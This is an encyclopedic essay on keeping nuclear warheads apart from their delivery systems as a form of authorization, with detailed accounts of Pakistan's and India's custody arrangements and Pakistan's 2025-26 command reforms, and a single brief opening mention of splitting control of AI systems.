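# Storing warheads apart from their delivery systems as a form of authorization, and the comparison with splitting control of AI

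## What separated storage is and how it can work as an authorization

Separated storage is the practice of keeping a nuclear warhead, or part of one, away from the missile or aircraft that would carry it to its target. Analysts associate it most with Pakistan and India, though Russia and the United States also store their shorter-range weapons this way in peacetime. If one organization has the warhead and another has the missile, neither can use the weapon alone. Dividing possession in this way partly serves the same purpose as a secret launch code in other arsenals. Proposals to divide control of an AI system among several holders rest on a similar idea.

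A nuclear warhead is the explosive device itself. The U.S. Department of Defense uses the word narrowly. It divides its stockpile into warheads and bombs, and a warhead is a weapon that must be engineered to suit the launch platform or delivery vehicle it connects to. Writers on storage use the word more loosely. *Lock them Up* (Podvig and Serrat, 2017), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, counts about 180 American "warheads" at European bases, all of them bombs. The looser sense suits a discussion of who holds what, since a bomb in a vault raises the same questions as a missile warhead in a container.

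The fissile core is the piece of uranium or plutonium inside a warhead that it needs to produce a nuclear explosion. The delivery system is the missile, aircraft or submarine that carries the warhead to its target. A warhead is mated when technicians have fitted it to its delivery system, and de-mated when the two are apart. Custody means physical possession of a component, with the duty to guard it and release it only on a valid order. A custodian is whoever has that duty.

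A state that practises separated storage chooses, in peacetime, to stop partway through assembling and deploying its nuclear weapons, and goes no further until it has a reason to. The US National Academies' *Nuclear Weapons* describes the American sequence. A specialized plant in Amarillo, Texas, puts the nuclear components together with the explosives and the electrical and mechanical parts. The finished weapon then travels to a military store, and it becomes ready for use only when crews mate it to a missile and place the missile in a launcher.

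### Three degrees of separation

Where the state stops makes a good deal of difference.

A state can keep the nuclear core out of the warhead. Without its core, the warhead cannot produce a nuclear explosion, even if someone steals, drops or fires it. Putting the core back takes trained technicians, so a scientific or technical body may be involved as well as the armed forces. In *Pakistan*, Mian cites assessments from the late 2000s that Pakistan stored its weapons this way and also kept the warheads off the missiles. Mian doubts that Pakistan's newer, smaller weapons are suited to this kind of storage.

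Separated storage can also mean keeping a complete warhead away from the missile or aircraft. The missile would still fly, but without a nuclear warhead. Distance matters almost as much here as the separation itself. American bombs in Europe are stored at the air bases whose aircraft would carry them. Russian officials describe their shorter-range weapons as concentrated in central storage, and one storage site in the Kaliningrad region is more than 1,000 kilometres from the national depot that supplies it. Both countries' warheads count as de-mated, but a crew could load a weapon stored at its own base far sooner than one kept at a distant depot. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, allows for this by distinguishing parts that are dispersed from parts that are separate but close together.

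The mildest form of separation keeps the launcher away from the unit that would fire it. For example, a mobile launcher stays in a guarded garrison, or a submarine stays in port. The weapon can be complete, but the unit has no access to it, so the barrier depends entirely on the guards and the gate.

A state can combine these measures and apply different ones to different weapons. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, an essay on nuclear command, control and communications outside the superpowers, points out that a country might keep its land-based missiles under tight central control to the end while giving its submarine crews usable weapons on the day they sail.

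### From storage to launch

The details vary by state and are mostly secret, but any weapon stored in pieces has to go through roughly the same steps.

| Step | What happens | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The political leadership decides to ready weapons and instructs the custodians | Anyone whose consent the rules require |
| Check | Each custodian establishes that the order is genuine and comes from someone entitled to give it | A custodian who finds the order invalid or cannot confirm it |
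| Release | The custodians open their stores and hand over the core, the warhead or the launcher | Each custodian, separately |
| Transport | Convoys or aircraft bring the parts to one place | Drivers, aircrew and escorts |
| Joining | Technicians complete the warhead if necessary and fit it to the delivery system | The technicians, or the unit that has to present its missile or aircraft |
| Launch order | The leadership orders the crew to fire | The crew, or the leadership by sending no order |

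These refusals differ in kind. A custodian who rejects a bad order at the check or the release is doing their job, while a driver who abandons the convoy or a technician who refuses to do the work is disobeying, even if the effect is the same. An arrangement that depends on the driver's conscience is weaker than one that gives a custodian a rule to follow and a locked door to enforce it.

The custodians also can no longer block a launch by withholding the warhead once it has been fitted to its delivery system and is in the hands of the launching unit. In Russia, a branch of the defence ministry called the 12th Main Directorate handles every nuclear weapon that is not mated to its delivery system. On an order to raise readiness, its troops truck the warheads in their containers from storage to a meeting point, where they fit them to the missiles. They keep custody of bombs and air-launched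 missiles on the airfield until they load them onto an aircraft that is ready to take off, at which point custody passes to the aircrew.

The Russian military rehearsed this in June 2024 with Belarusian launching units. Interfax, in *Russian Defense Ministry reports practicing transportation of dummy nuclear weapons*, quotes the directorate's head, Igor Kolesnikov, as saying that Russian custodians brought dummy munitions to field depots near a Belarusian missile brigade and to an airfield, then prepared the missiles and armed the aircraft together with the Belarusians. Litnarovych reports in the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media that Moscow claimed, in a later exercise, to have delivered actual warheads to such field depots.

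With an electronic lock, a unit holds a complete weapon but needs a code to use it, so the leadership can keep control even after the weapons have gone out to the field. Separated storage gives the leadership no such control once the warheads are joined to their delivery systems. The timing of assembly therefore matters as much as the separation itself.

### Always and never

Separated storage involves a conflict that specialists call the always/never dilemma. Leaders want nuclear weapons that always work when they properly order their use and never work otherwise. Arceneaux explains that measures that serve one aim tend to damage the other. Giving commanders in the field the ability to fire lets the force respond quickly and survive the loss of the capital, but it leaves fewer people to stop a mistake or a mutiny. Requiring several approvals makes misuse harder, but it slows the response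 and gives an enemy more time to destroy the weapons or the people who give the orders. Separated storage favors "never". It adds custodians who can stop a rogue officer, but an enemy can kill those custodians or cut them off.

The political scientist Peter Feaver supplied the usual names for the two approaches, which are assertive control, where the centre keeps the means of using the weapons, and delegative control, where commanders hold those means. In *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*, Feaver (1992) offered a deductive framework because reliable data on countries beyond the superpowers were scarce. The two kinds of control differ in what happens when the centre stops communicating. An assertive system tends to fail safe, meaning that the weapons stay unused (or, from the point of view of a leader who wanted to retaliate, that they fail impotent). A delegative system can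 fail deadly, because the people holding the weapons can still fire them.

Narang used this pair of terms in earlier work but later found it too static. His argument distinguishes the authority to use a weapon from the ability to use it. A president may always keep sole authority, but someone in the military must eventually be able to fire, so every state hands over the ability at some point. Narang distinguishes four times when this can happen: in peacetime, early in a conflict, in the middle, and very late. Arceneaux uses three, and calls systems "conditional control" if they are centralized in peacetime and pass down the ability to use weapons early in a crisis.

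Two states that keep every warhead in a depot in peacetime can differ in how early in a crisis they give missile units the ability to fire. China does so late, on Narang's reading of open sources. A central depot supplies smaller storage sites, the chair of the Central Military Commission apparently has to approve every step up in readiness, and the missile units seem to get the ability to fire only along with the order to do so. They reportedly practise joining warheads to missiles under the conditions that would follow a nuclear attack on China. To wait that long, a state needs communications that it trusts to survive such an attack.

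Poorer or newer nuclear states may have no such communications. Narang suggests that they rely on physical separation in peacetime because it is what they can afford, and that they may have to give up control when they assemble the weapons. Control would then pass all at once to units that have seldom handled a live weapon. If that is right, separation alone gives a government firm control in peacetime but little once the weapons are assembled. Narang presents this as a hypothesis, based on incentives, about forces whose inner workings are closely guarded secrets.

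### When a split works as an authorization

Keeping the parts in different places is not enough to make their holders' consent count. Four conditions have to hold:

1. Every part is necessary.
2. Nobody can get a substitute for a missing part.
3. The custodians do not answer to one superior.
4. Each custodian releases its part only on an order it can recognize as valid.

A fissile core meets the condition of necessity about as well as any object could. A launcher behind a fence meets it only loosely, because the weapon may be complete and a determined unit would only have to get past the fence. In general, the more integral the withheld part is to the weapon, the less the arrangement depends on which side has more soldiers at the storage site.

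Substitutes are easier to overlook. An air force with one squadron able to carry the bomb may well have another. An agency that manufactures cores may have spares, or may be able to make one that no one else has on record. The exercises in Belarus show that a split can constrain only one of the parties. The Belarusian brigade has launchers but no warheads, and only Russian custodians can supply the warheads, so Moscow has a veto over Minsk. But Russia has its own missiles and aircraft, so if Belarusian crews refused to take part, it would lose those launchers but could still use nuclear weapons.

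The condition about superiors is the hardest to judge from official descriptions. Two organizations with different names, uniforms and barracks may report to the same general, who can order both to release what they hold. A split guards only against misuse by people below the point where the custodians' chains of command meet. In Russia the 12th Main Directorate and the missile forces meet at the defence ministry, so their separation can stop a brigade commander but not, by itself, a minister. Russia has a different safeguard higher up. By Arceneaux's account, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff must act jointly to authorize use. In China every approval leads to one person, the chair, so the arrangement may protect very well against a disloyal missile base but doesn't protect against the chair.

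The strength of a split therefore depends on whom it is meant to restrain. It may be a strong check on a colonel but no check on a head of government. To assess a claim that a state "requires several bodies to act", we also need to know whom those bodies obey.

A custodian who releases a warhead to anyone who sounds senior enough on the telephone adds little besides delay. For separated storage to work as an authorization, the custodian has to know who is entitled to give the order, be able to tell a genuine message from a forged one, and refuse to release the warhead until the order is verified. This strictness brings back the always/never dilemma, because the custodian will also withhold the warhead if a genuine order arrives garbled or never arrives. Narang mentions rumours that North Korea at one time relied on its mobile phone network for nuclear command, which an enemy would probably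 jam as soon as a crisis began. Custodians would then have to choose between releasing weapons without a proper order and keeping them in storage during a war.

### Other reasons for keeping weapons apart

A state may store its warheads apart from their delivery systems for several reasons other than to create a check, and all of them can lead to the same depots. So none of this shows that such a state intended to create a check.

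Safety is the plainest reason for separated storage. A warhead without its core cannot cause a nuclear explosion in a fire or road accident, and a missile without its warhead cannot start a nuclear war through a technical fault. Separation also helps protect against theft, though Narang adds that central storage protects more reliably against extremists from outside than against insiders. Cost is another reason, since some states cannot pay for elaborate command systems.

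A government that has not admitted to having nuclear weapons may store them in parts to keep them secret, since fewer people need to know about stored parts than about missiles on alert with trained crews. Separated storage also leaves the government something to reveal. Narang describes states that planned to frighten a powerful friend into helping them by assembling or testing a weapon in the middle of a losing war. That plan works only if the weapons are not already assembled.

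Much of the separation in Europe is meant to reassure other countries. Podvig and Serrat trace it to unilateral steps over several decades, the best known in the autumn of 1991. President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its short-range ground-launched weapons and take tactical ones off its ships, and Mikhail Gorbachev answered the next month with promises of elimination and central storage. Podvig and Serrat want to turn this practice into a binding agreement, under which inspectors would confirm that operational bases held no warheads, without seeing or counting the ones in the depots. They favor separation because it makes getting weapons ready take longer and require a conscious decision. They are concerned about escalation between Russia and NATO, and do not propose giving a Russian or American custodian the right to refuse its own government.

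One motive for separated storage does amount to wanting a check. Arceneaux holds that assertive control typically comes from political leaders' distrust of their own armed forces and their unwillingness to let powerful officers into nuclear decisions. A photograph of two depots cannot show that this was the reason in a particular country. Showing that takes evidence such as a law that names the custodians, testimony from someone who designed the system, or a record of an argument over who should hold the cores. The effect of a split can also differ from the motive for it. A split may stop a mutinous commander even if the government adopted it to save money. If the army ends up guarding both halves, the split will restrain nobody, even if the government adopted it to restrain the army.

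## Pakistan: what officials and laws say

In November 2013 Samar Mubarakmand, a scientist who had directed the state body that develops Pakistan's nuclear weapons and missiles, gave an unusually specific account of how the country stores its warheads. Mubarakmand said that each one is "stored in three to four different parts at three to four different locations", and that technicians assemble it only at the last moment before a launch. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), part of a regular series of estimates of the arsenal, still quoted the remark twelve years later.

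Mubarakmand once headed weapons development and should know how the weapons are taken apart, but he was also answering an accusation. Kerr and Nikitin (2016), in *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons*, a report for the US Congress, trace his remark to a news article of 9 November 2013 about Pakistan's denial that it had made weapons for Saudi Arabia. Two days earlier, the BBC's Newsnight had alleged that such weapons existed and were ready for delivery. The Express Tribune's *Govt rubbishes BBC report on Saudis ordering nukes from Pakistan* (2013) and Dawn's *Pakistan denies reports Saudis funded nuclear program* (2013) report the government's angry response. A weapon stored in pieces at several sites is not ready for delivery, so his description of the storage also served as a rebuttal.

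That is a reason to be careful with the account's most absolute claim, that a weapon nobody needs to launch "is never available in assembled form", though it doesn't make the account false. Mubarakmand had left the post by then, and Pakistan was adding smaller weapons that may not suit unassembled storage, as Hoodbhoy and Mian (2016) also caution.

Mubarakmand did not speak for the Strategic Plans Division (SPD), which looks after the warheads. The SPD is the secretariat of the National Command Authority (NCA), Pakistan's top body for nuclear decisions. On an undated web page with figures from 2014, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) said it was widely believed that Pakistan stored warheads apart from their delivery systems, but that the SPD "has never confirmed such arrangements". This does not contradict Mubarakmand's statement. Kristensen and colleagues write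 that the government does not regularly publish an account of its nuclear posture, and that details usually come from retired officials speaking for themselves.

### Warheads, cores and assembly time

The main exception came in January 2003, when Pervez Musharraf, then president and army chief, said that Pakistan did not permit missiles and warheads together and that "There is a geographical separation between them." Clary (2010), in *Thinking about Pakistan's Nuclear Security in Peacetime, Crisis and War*, quotes the statement and treats it as well corroborated. Musharraf was drawing a contrast with Cold War Europe, where weapons stood ready to fire. A long military standoff with India had ended a few months earlier and had alarmed foreign governments, so he had a strong incentive to sound relaxed. Still, he commanded the army and chaired the National Command Authority (NCA), and no Pakistani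 with more authority has described the practice in public.

Musharraf's words refer to keeping warheads apart from missiles. They don't show that Pakistan also removes the fissile core from the warhead. Clary finds a consensus in public sources on the separation of warheads from missiles, but calls the separation of cores from warheads "less clear".

The earliest testimony on cores comes from two Italian scientists who visited Islamabad for the Landau Network, an arms control institution, when the war in Afghanistan had raised worldwide concern about the safety of Pakistan's weapons. Their paper, *Nuclear safety, nuclear stability and nuclear strategy in Pakistan* (Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini, 2002), reports that Musharraf had declared the bombs to be in a "disassembled state". The scientists' own interpretation, which is reasonable, was that this "probably" meant the core was in one place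 and the non-nuclear components in another.

They also met Khalid Kidwai, the general who headed the SPD from its beginning. Kidwai told them that Pakistan could assemble its bombs "very quickly". (The visitors warn that their quotations convey what people meant, but perhaps not their exact words.) Kidwai had two audiences. Disassembled weapons would reassure Western governments, which feared theft by extremists. But India had to believe that Pakistan could retaliate, and weapons that took days to assemble might not deter it. Saying that the weapons were disassembled but could be assembled quickly suited both audiences. The visitors recognized that keeping weapons disassembled does less to maintain control in a crisis if they can be assembled quickly.

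Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who had served under Kidwai in the SPD, stated in *Nuclear Security in Pakistan* (2009) that Pakistan does not mate its weapons with their delivery systems or deploy them in peacetime. The article was a reply to Western fears that the Taliban might seize a bomb. *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (Khan, 2019) described nuclear units training on their missiles and aircraft in their own garrisons while the SPD's security division guarded the warheads elsewhere. Khan was less definite about components, writing that the "surest system" would be storage with weapons unmated and essential parts separated, which reads as much like advice as description.

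In that later essay Khan explains why Pakistan moved away from what he calls a relaxed posture. India had developed plans for a fast conventional attack with little or no warning, and Pakistan wanted weapons it could move quickly from safe storage to the field. Unlike NATO in the Cold War, it would deploy them on its own territory and over short distances. Kristensen and colleagues quote a 2024 speech in which Kidwai, by then an adviser to the NCA, rejected any promise not to use nuclear weapons first and spoke of an "operationally ready nuclear capability". That phrase is easier to reconcile with parts kept in two depots a short drive apart than with parts scattered over four distant sites.

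None of these men said how many kilometres separate the warheads from their delivery systems or how many hours assembly takes. An outsider therefore cannot tell from their testimony whether separation would delay an unauthorized launch by a few hours or several days.

### Two people, three people and codes

Kidwai told the Italian visitors about a second safeguard, a "3-men rule" under which three people must decide together on any procedure involving nuclear weapons. Khan and Naeem Salik, another retired brigadier from the SPD, later described a two-man rule that becomes a three-man rule in some cases. Clary notes that neither explained which cases, or who the people were.

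A rule of this kind differs from divided custody because two sergeants in one bunker can satisfy it. Clary suggests that the three may be the commander of the missile launch team, an SPD representative who accompanies the team, and the chief technician from the weapons laboratories, which would involve three organizations. But Clary could not establish whether all three would receive one order through one channel or separate orders through their own superiors. A single forged message could deceive all three if they receive the same order, whereas someone planning a rogue launch would have to corrupt three chains of command if the orders are separate.

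Accounts of Pakistan's use of codes changed over a few years. In 2002 Kidwai said that Pakistan had no permissive action links, which are coded locks on nuclear weapons. Experts whom Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini met at an Islamabad institute argued that a weapon in pieces did not need such a lock. They also argued that fitting one might suggest that Pakistan meant to keep its weapons assembled and respond faster.

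Two years later, in a television interview, Mubarakmand described codes already in use. Kenneth Luongo, a former adviser to the US secretary of energy, and Salik drew on that interview in a 2007 article in *Arms Control Today*. According to Clary, they wrote that every Pakistani warhead now had a code lock. In 2006 Kidwai reportedly claimed that Pakistan had the "functional equivalent" of a two-man rule and permissive action links. Khalid Banuri and Adil Sultan, also of the SPD, claimed only that no single person could operate a weapon system or order its use. In 2019 Khan thought it likely that technicians build codes into the warheads at assembly and that the SPD releases the codes once the NCA authorizes use.

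Such codes would let the SPD keep control after a warhead leaves the depot, if the locks are good enough. Clary cites the analyst Ashley Tellis, who believed that Pakistan could make padlocks for containers but was less sure that it had locks built into a weapon's design. Clary adds that many technical barriers may disappear when crews take the weapon out of storage and mate it.

If the Islamabad experts were right, the reports of locks also matter for storage, because a state with good locks has less need to keep its weapons in pieces. Mubarakmand's 2004 statement about codes and his 2013 statement about scattered parts could both be accurate, since a careful state might want both safeguards. But the lack of locks in 2002 doesn't show that Pakistan must still rely on separation.

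### Who holds what

The prime minister chairs the NCA. When Parliament set it up by law in 2010, its other members were the ministers of foreign affairs, defence, finance and interior, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, the heads of the army, navy and air force, and the director general of the SPD. The NCA has two committees. One deals with the use of the weapons and has the foreign minister as deputy chair. The other deals with their development, and its deputy chair was the chairman of the joint chiefs. According to Kerr and Nikitin, a launch requires a consensus within the NCA, with the prime minister casting the final vote.

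The SPD carries out what the NCA decides. An army lieutenant general heads it, and its staff includes officers from all three services. Khan says it directs operational planning, budgets and storage, and controls every movement and deployment of the nuclear forces. Its security division had about 9,000 to 10,000 people when Clary wrote. By 2015, an SPD official put the staff of its security and intelligence divisions at more than 25,000.

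The army, navy and air force each have a strategic command that trains the crews and maintains the missiles or aircraft. Kidwai said in 2015 that the services had received "only day-to-day administrative control, some kind of technical control", while operational control stayed with the NCA and the SPD.

According to these accounts, the SPD's guards hold the warheads in peacetime and the services hold the delivery systems. In practice, the claim that use in Pakistan requires several bodies to act rests mainly on this division. The testimony for it is fairly good, although most of it comes from people who built the system or worked in it.

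### Are the custodians independent?

The SPD, which holds the warheads, and the service commands, which hold the missiles, are separate organizations with their own staff and premises. Until 2025, however, the SPD worked under the chairman of the joint chiefs, who by Khan's account also had operational control of the service commands. Both therefore answered to one four-star officer, well below the prime minister, and the separation by itself would not have stopped that officer.

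The scientists are not independent either. Mian lists the uranium enrichment laboratory, the atomic energy commission and the weapons development complex as parts of the infrastructure the SPD manages. Mian also cites a report that placed all the separated components at military bases. If the report is right, someone collecting the parts would deal only with military guards.

The history supports this. After the 1998 nuclear tests, the army chief, Jehangir Karamat, asked Kidwai to recommend a command system. The next army chief, Musharraf, approved the plan that December, and the officers briefed the elected prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, the following April. By the time the government announced the NCA in February 2000, Musharraf had overthrown Sharif. Arceneaux usually attributes tight control to politicians' distrust of their own armed forces, but that explanation fits badly here because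 the army designed the system. The army seems more likely to have wanted protection against theft, accidents and disobedient subordinates than against its own leaders. Asked in January 2008 whether militants could get at the weapons, Musharraf answered that the SPD "is like an army unit", from which nobody could take even a bullet.

The civilians on the NCA, above all the prime minister, are the check on the generals. Kidwai assured the Italian visitors in 2002 that practically all nuclear decisions rested with the head of government and that there were no plans to delegate them. The head of government at the time was Musharraf, who was also the army chief, so the army chief would make those decisions.

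The law has since made a civilian the chair of the NCA. Musharraf's ordinance of December 2007 gave the NCA's powers to its chair, who was then the president. The chair could delegate any of them to the head of the SPD or to anyone else he thought fit. President Asif Ali Zardari handed the chair to the prime minister in November 2009, and Parliament passed an amended version of the ordinance as the National Command Authority Act, 2010. The Act allows up to 25 years in prison for leaking secret information. In Khan's reading, the prime minister can still delegate powers to the chairman of the joint chiefs or the head of the SPD, and the Act made their headquarters the authority on nuclear matters in law as well as in fact.

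The prime minister can refuse to delegate, which gives civilians a formal veto, though Khan doubts its value. Sharif's party promised to reform the NCA before he returned to office in 2013, but he did not reform it. Khan finds it hard to believe that Sharif, who was at odds with the army for most of his tenure, had complete command in nuclear matters.

Pakistani officials have a serious answer to the complaint that everything runs through one hierarchy, which is that the programme previously ran without one and it went badly. According to Khan's 2009 article, no single office supervised the nuclear programme before the SPD, and its managers had no authority to question what the scientists were doing. A. Q. Khan, who ran the uranium enrichment laboratory, used that freedom to sell nuclear technology abroad. The laboratory's own security staff guarded its innermost perimeter, and they answered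 to him. After the scandal, the SPD took over that perimeter and began tallying how much nuclear material the plants produced and wasted. On this view, unified management makes it harder for a dishonest custodian to act unsupervised.

The argument is strong for guarding and accounting, but weaker for giving one officer authority over both halves of a weapon. The enrichment laboratory failed because nobody outside it could inspect it, and a single inspectorate can examine every depot without the power to order the release of a warhead. A state could unify the bookkeeping and still require two separate consents for release. The Pakistani accounts describe something closer to unifying both the bookkeeping and the consent.

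### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 Pakistan changed the top of this hierarchy through the 27th Amendment, which rewrote Article 243 of the constitution, on command of the armed forces. According to The Express Tribune's *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank* (2026), the amendment abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs and created two others, Chief of Defence Forces and Commander of the National Strategic Command. The first Chief of Defence Forces is Field Marshal Asim Munir, who is also the army chief.

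The *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* (Gazette of Pakistan, 2025) says that the prime minister "may" appoint the new commander for three years from among the generals of the Pakistan Army, on the army chief's recommendation. The prime minister sets the terms of service and can reappoint the commander or extend the tenure, again on the army chief's recommendation. No court can review these decisions, and the ordinary rules on a general's retirement and removal do not apply while the commander is in office.

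The law on the NCA had to change because the office of chairman of the joint chiefs ceased to exist on 27 November 2025. The National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026), in the version that the assembly passed, replaces the chairman with the army chief throughout the 2010 Act. It also adds the new commander to the members and removes one existing entry, evidently the army chief's old seat, since the substitution would otherwise list him twice. The changes take effect retroactively from the date the office ended.

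| | Before 27 November 2025 | Under the new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Chair of the NCA | Prime minister | Prime minister |
| Officer with the joint chiefs chairman's functions under the 2010 Act | Chairman of the joint chiefs | Army chief, who is also Chief of Defence Forces |
| Service members of the NCA, apart from the head of the SPD | Chairman of the joint chiefs; heads of the army, navy and air force | Army chief; heads of the navy and air force; Commander of the National Strategic Command |
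| Who proposes the commander | No such post | Army chief |

The number of seats stays the same, but the law now reserves two of the four service seats for army officers, one of whom is appointed on the other's recommendation.

The prime minister still chairs the NCA and can reject a nominee. But the Army Act does not provide for appointing a navy or air force officer, or anyone the army chief has not nominated.

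Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif used the power on 24 July 2026, when he promoted Lieutenant General Aamer Raza to four-star rank and made him commander. Raza had been the army's chief of the general staff, a senior post under Munir. Officers reach the commander's job through the army chief's office, though Raza may still prove independent-minded.

The government's statement to the assembly describes its bill to amend the 2010 NCA Act as a consequential change to bring the Act into line with the constitution. The Army Act mentions larger aims in connection with the Chief of Defence Forces, including the integration of the services and "optimum jointness". Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, an American research institute, had made a security argument for a single line of command in 2008, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that the army's unity of command was essential for nuclear security,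 and that prolonged infighting among the president, the prime minister and the army chief could endanger it.

The opposing case was also familiar before these laws. The Pakistani physicist Pervez Hoodbhoy made it in *“Trust Us” Is Not Enough in Pakistan*, a letter published by the Arms Control Association in reply to Luongo and Salik, who had written that Pakistan's nuclear security had shown no systemic failure. Hoodbhoy asked how anyone could know, since no oversight body existed, and warned that nobody could guarantee that the custodians would always be responsible to the government. Luongo and Salik answered that Pakistan had kept control of its weapons through its recent political crisis, as other nuclear states had through assassinations and terrorist attacks. Their answer covers theft and disorder, but not a disagreement between the army's leaders and an elected government, when independent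 custodians would matter most.

The new texts make Hoodbhoy's second worry harder to dismiss. When the chairman of the joint chiefs and the army chief were different people, an army chief who gave the missile units a rogue order would still have needed another four-star officer's cooperation to get the warheads out. This was a weak safeguard, since it relied on rivalry or conscience at the top of one officer corps. If the SPD now answers to the army chief as it did to the chairman, that safeguard no longer exists. Outside review is still only under discussion. In May 2026, American and Pakistani experts and officials met online to discuss how each country might examine its own safeguards against nuclear mistakes and misuse, according to NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026).

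Neither the Army Act nor the NCA bill mentions storage, assembly or the separation of warheads from missiles. A government could comply with both whether it kept each core in its own vault or kept complete weapons on launchers. The Army Act also does not list the new commander's duties. It does not specify whether the SPD's guards take their orders from Raza or from Munir, or whether Raza could refuse an order from Munir to release the warheads.

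## India: what insiders and interview-based studies report

India divides each nuclear weapon among two civilian scientific agencies and the armed forces, according to a June 2016 account published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC), a laboratory of the Department of Atomic Energy, reportedly holds the fissile cores. The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), which develops missiles and other weapons for the defence ministry, holds the non-nuclear assemblies, meaning the rest of the warhead. The army, navy and air force hold the delivery systems. Indian Defence Review, an Indian military journal, also reports that the military, the atomic energy authorities and DRDO have joint custody of the weapons.

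If these accounts are right, India divides control of its nuclear weapons further than Pakistan does. In Pakistan, a single secretariat under an army general guards the warheads. An Indian general who wanted a usable weapon would need parts from two organizations that the general does not command.

The best-known description of such a force comes from the American analyst Ashley Tellis's 2001 book on India's arsenal after the 1998 nuclear tests. Tellis called it a "force-in-being", meaning that India kept its warheads in unassembled parts under strict civilian control, stored the delivery systems elsewhere, and could bring everything together in an emergency.

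### The evidence from insiders

When the Indian government announced its nuclear command system in 2003, it named the bodies that decide on nuclear use but not the holders of the cores. Archives don't help either, because India stopped declassifying even minor defence records from the late 1950s onward (Kampani 2014, *Author's Response to H-Diplo*). The officials who ran the weapons programme in the 1990s also avoided writing things down. Some drew up plans in pencil, so that their own staff would not notice, and destroyed them soon after the meeting.

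The remaining evidence comes from interviews, many of them conducted by the political scientist Gaurav Kampani for *New Delhi's Long Nuclear Journey* (Kampani, 2014) and for a later book. Interviewees for the book include former secretaries of the Department of Atomic Energy and former commanders of the nuclear forces, who worked on opposite sides of the reported division. Many interviewees for the article spoke anonymously. The scholar Jayita Sarkar, in South Asian Voices' *Article Review*, objected that this makes the findings very hard to verify. Kampani agreed that archives would be better but said there were none to use.

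Interviews are probably more reliable about who held which part than about why they held it or how ready the weapons are today. A retired air force officer who complains that scientists shut the service out may also want it to have a larger role. Borja and Ramana, in the Nautilus Institute's *Command and Control of Nuclear Weapons in India*, warn that retired officers tend to mix what exists with what they recommend. Agreement between studies is also weaker support than it looks, because several researchers may have heard the same story from the same few people. Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, also relies on interviews with political and military elites, and Kampani describes the circle of officials who remember the 1990s as small and dwindling.

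### How scientists became the custodians

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 but did not make a weapon until much later. According to Kampani's *India's Nuclear Proliferation Policy*, the prime minister formally authorized work on weapons only in the spring of 1989. When a crisis with Pakistan over Kashmir began the following winter, India had no ready arsenal, and the scientists had not yet shown their prototype to the air force, which would have to drop the bomb.

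Kampani attributes this to secrecy. Indian leaders feared that the United States would press them to give up the programme, and in the early and mid-1990s they particularly feared that it would block loans from the International Monetary Fund. They therefore confined the work to an informal network of scientists and civilian officials. The Arms Control Association's *Twenty-Five Years of Overt Nuclear India* also says that semi-secrecy limited the steps India could take towards a ready force. On this account, nobody had to decide that scientists should be the custodians, because they made the parts and kept them as long as the armed forces were not supposed to know about them.

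There is also some evidence of deliberate design. The journalist Raj Chengappa reports that V. P. Singh, prime minister from 1989 to 1990, found it "scary" that nuclear weapons were a matter between the prime minister and a scientific adviser. Singh asked Arun Singh, a former junior defence minister, to recommend a proper system. Arun Singh discovered that neither BARC nor DRDO knew how far the other had got. His committee proposed telling the service chiefs about the weapons and dividing warhead assembly among many agencies, as a safeguard against misuse. But the report arrived under a caretaker government, which by convention takes no major decisions.

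A later prime minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, took up the idea. By Chengappa's account, Rao asked the head of DRDO, A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, for a system that would spread the cores across several sites around the country and let crews join them to their assemblies as fast as possible. The command to trigger the bomb would stay strictly with civilians, and at least three agencies would have to work together to prepare a bomb for launch.

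The story is second-hand, but it is better evidence of intent than anything comparable from Pakistan, because it describes a head of government asking that several people's consent be required, rather than ending up with that requirement without having asked for it.

Whether distrust of the army explains this is disputed. Kampani thinks it does not, because the network kept civilians almost as ignorant as soldiers. *When, exactly, did India get a nuclear weapon?* (2014) quotes a passage from his article in which a senior defence official pointed out that the defence minister had not been told and asked, "So why should the armed services chiefs be told?" The official considered the chiefs trustworthy but worried that their staff or drivers might be spies. Kampani adds that after 1998, when India no longer had a secret to keep, its leaders readily gave the military a part in nuclear planning,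 although relations between politicians and officers had not fundamentally changed.

Sarkar thought secrecy was too simple an explanation and suggested that a shortage of money and foreign restrictions on technology had also slowed India down. Kampani replied that India had always funded its weapons scientists generously and had got round the restrictions. Anit Mukherjee and George Perkovich also responded to the article in *Secrecy, Civil-Military Relations, and India's Nuclear Weapons Program*, an exchange with Kampani (Mukherjee, Perkovich and Kampani, 2014).

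Kampani's argument is convincing about information but less conclusive about custody, because a government can tell its generals everything and still not want them to hold the cores. Rao's reported insistence on a civilian trigger suggests that civilian control mattered for its own sake, even if fear of leaks was the bigger reason for excluding the generals from discussions.

India's doctrine helped the arrangement to last. The government has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, and a country that means only to retaliate can take hours to assemble its weapons. Keeping warheads apart from their delivery systems may also make the pledge more believable. Ghoshal (2016), in *India's Recessed Deterrence*, argues that de-mating weapons strengthens a no-first-use policy because it gives an adversary less reason to fear a surprise attack. But the arrangement can hardly have come from the doctrine,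 because the government formally adopted the policy in January 2003, well over a decade after the scientists had begun building weapons and looking after them.

### The command system of 2003

On 4 January 2003 the Cabinet Committee on Security, a small group of senior ministers, announced India's Nuclear Command Authority, which has two parts. Only the Political Council, under the prime minister, can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. The Executive Council, under the national security adviser, advises the Political Council and carries out its directives.

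The same announcement provided for a commander-in-chief of the Strategic Forces Command (SFC), who manages and administers the nuclear forces. The command's staff come from all three services, and the post of commander has rotated among them. Teja Mohan Asthana, an air force officer, held it first, and Lieutenant General Dinesh Singh Rana, an army officer, has held it since 2025.

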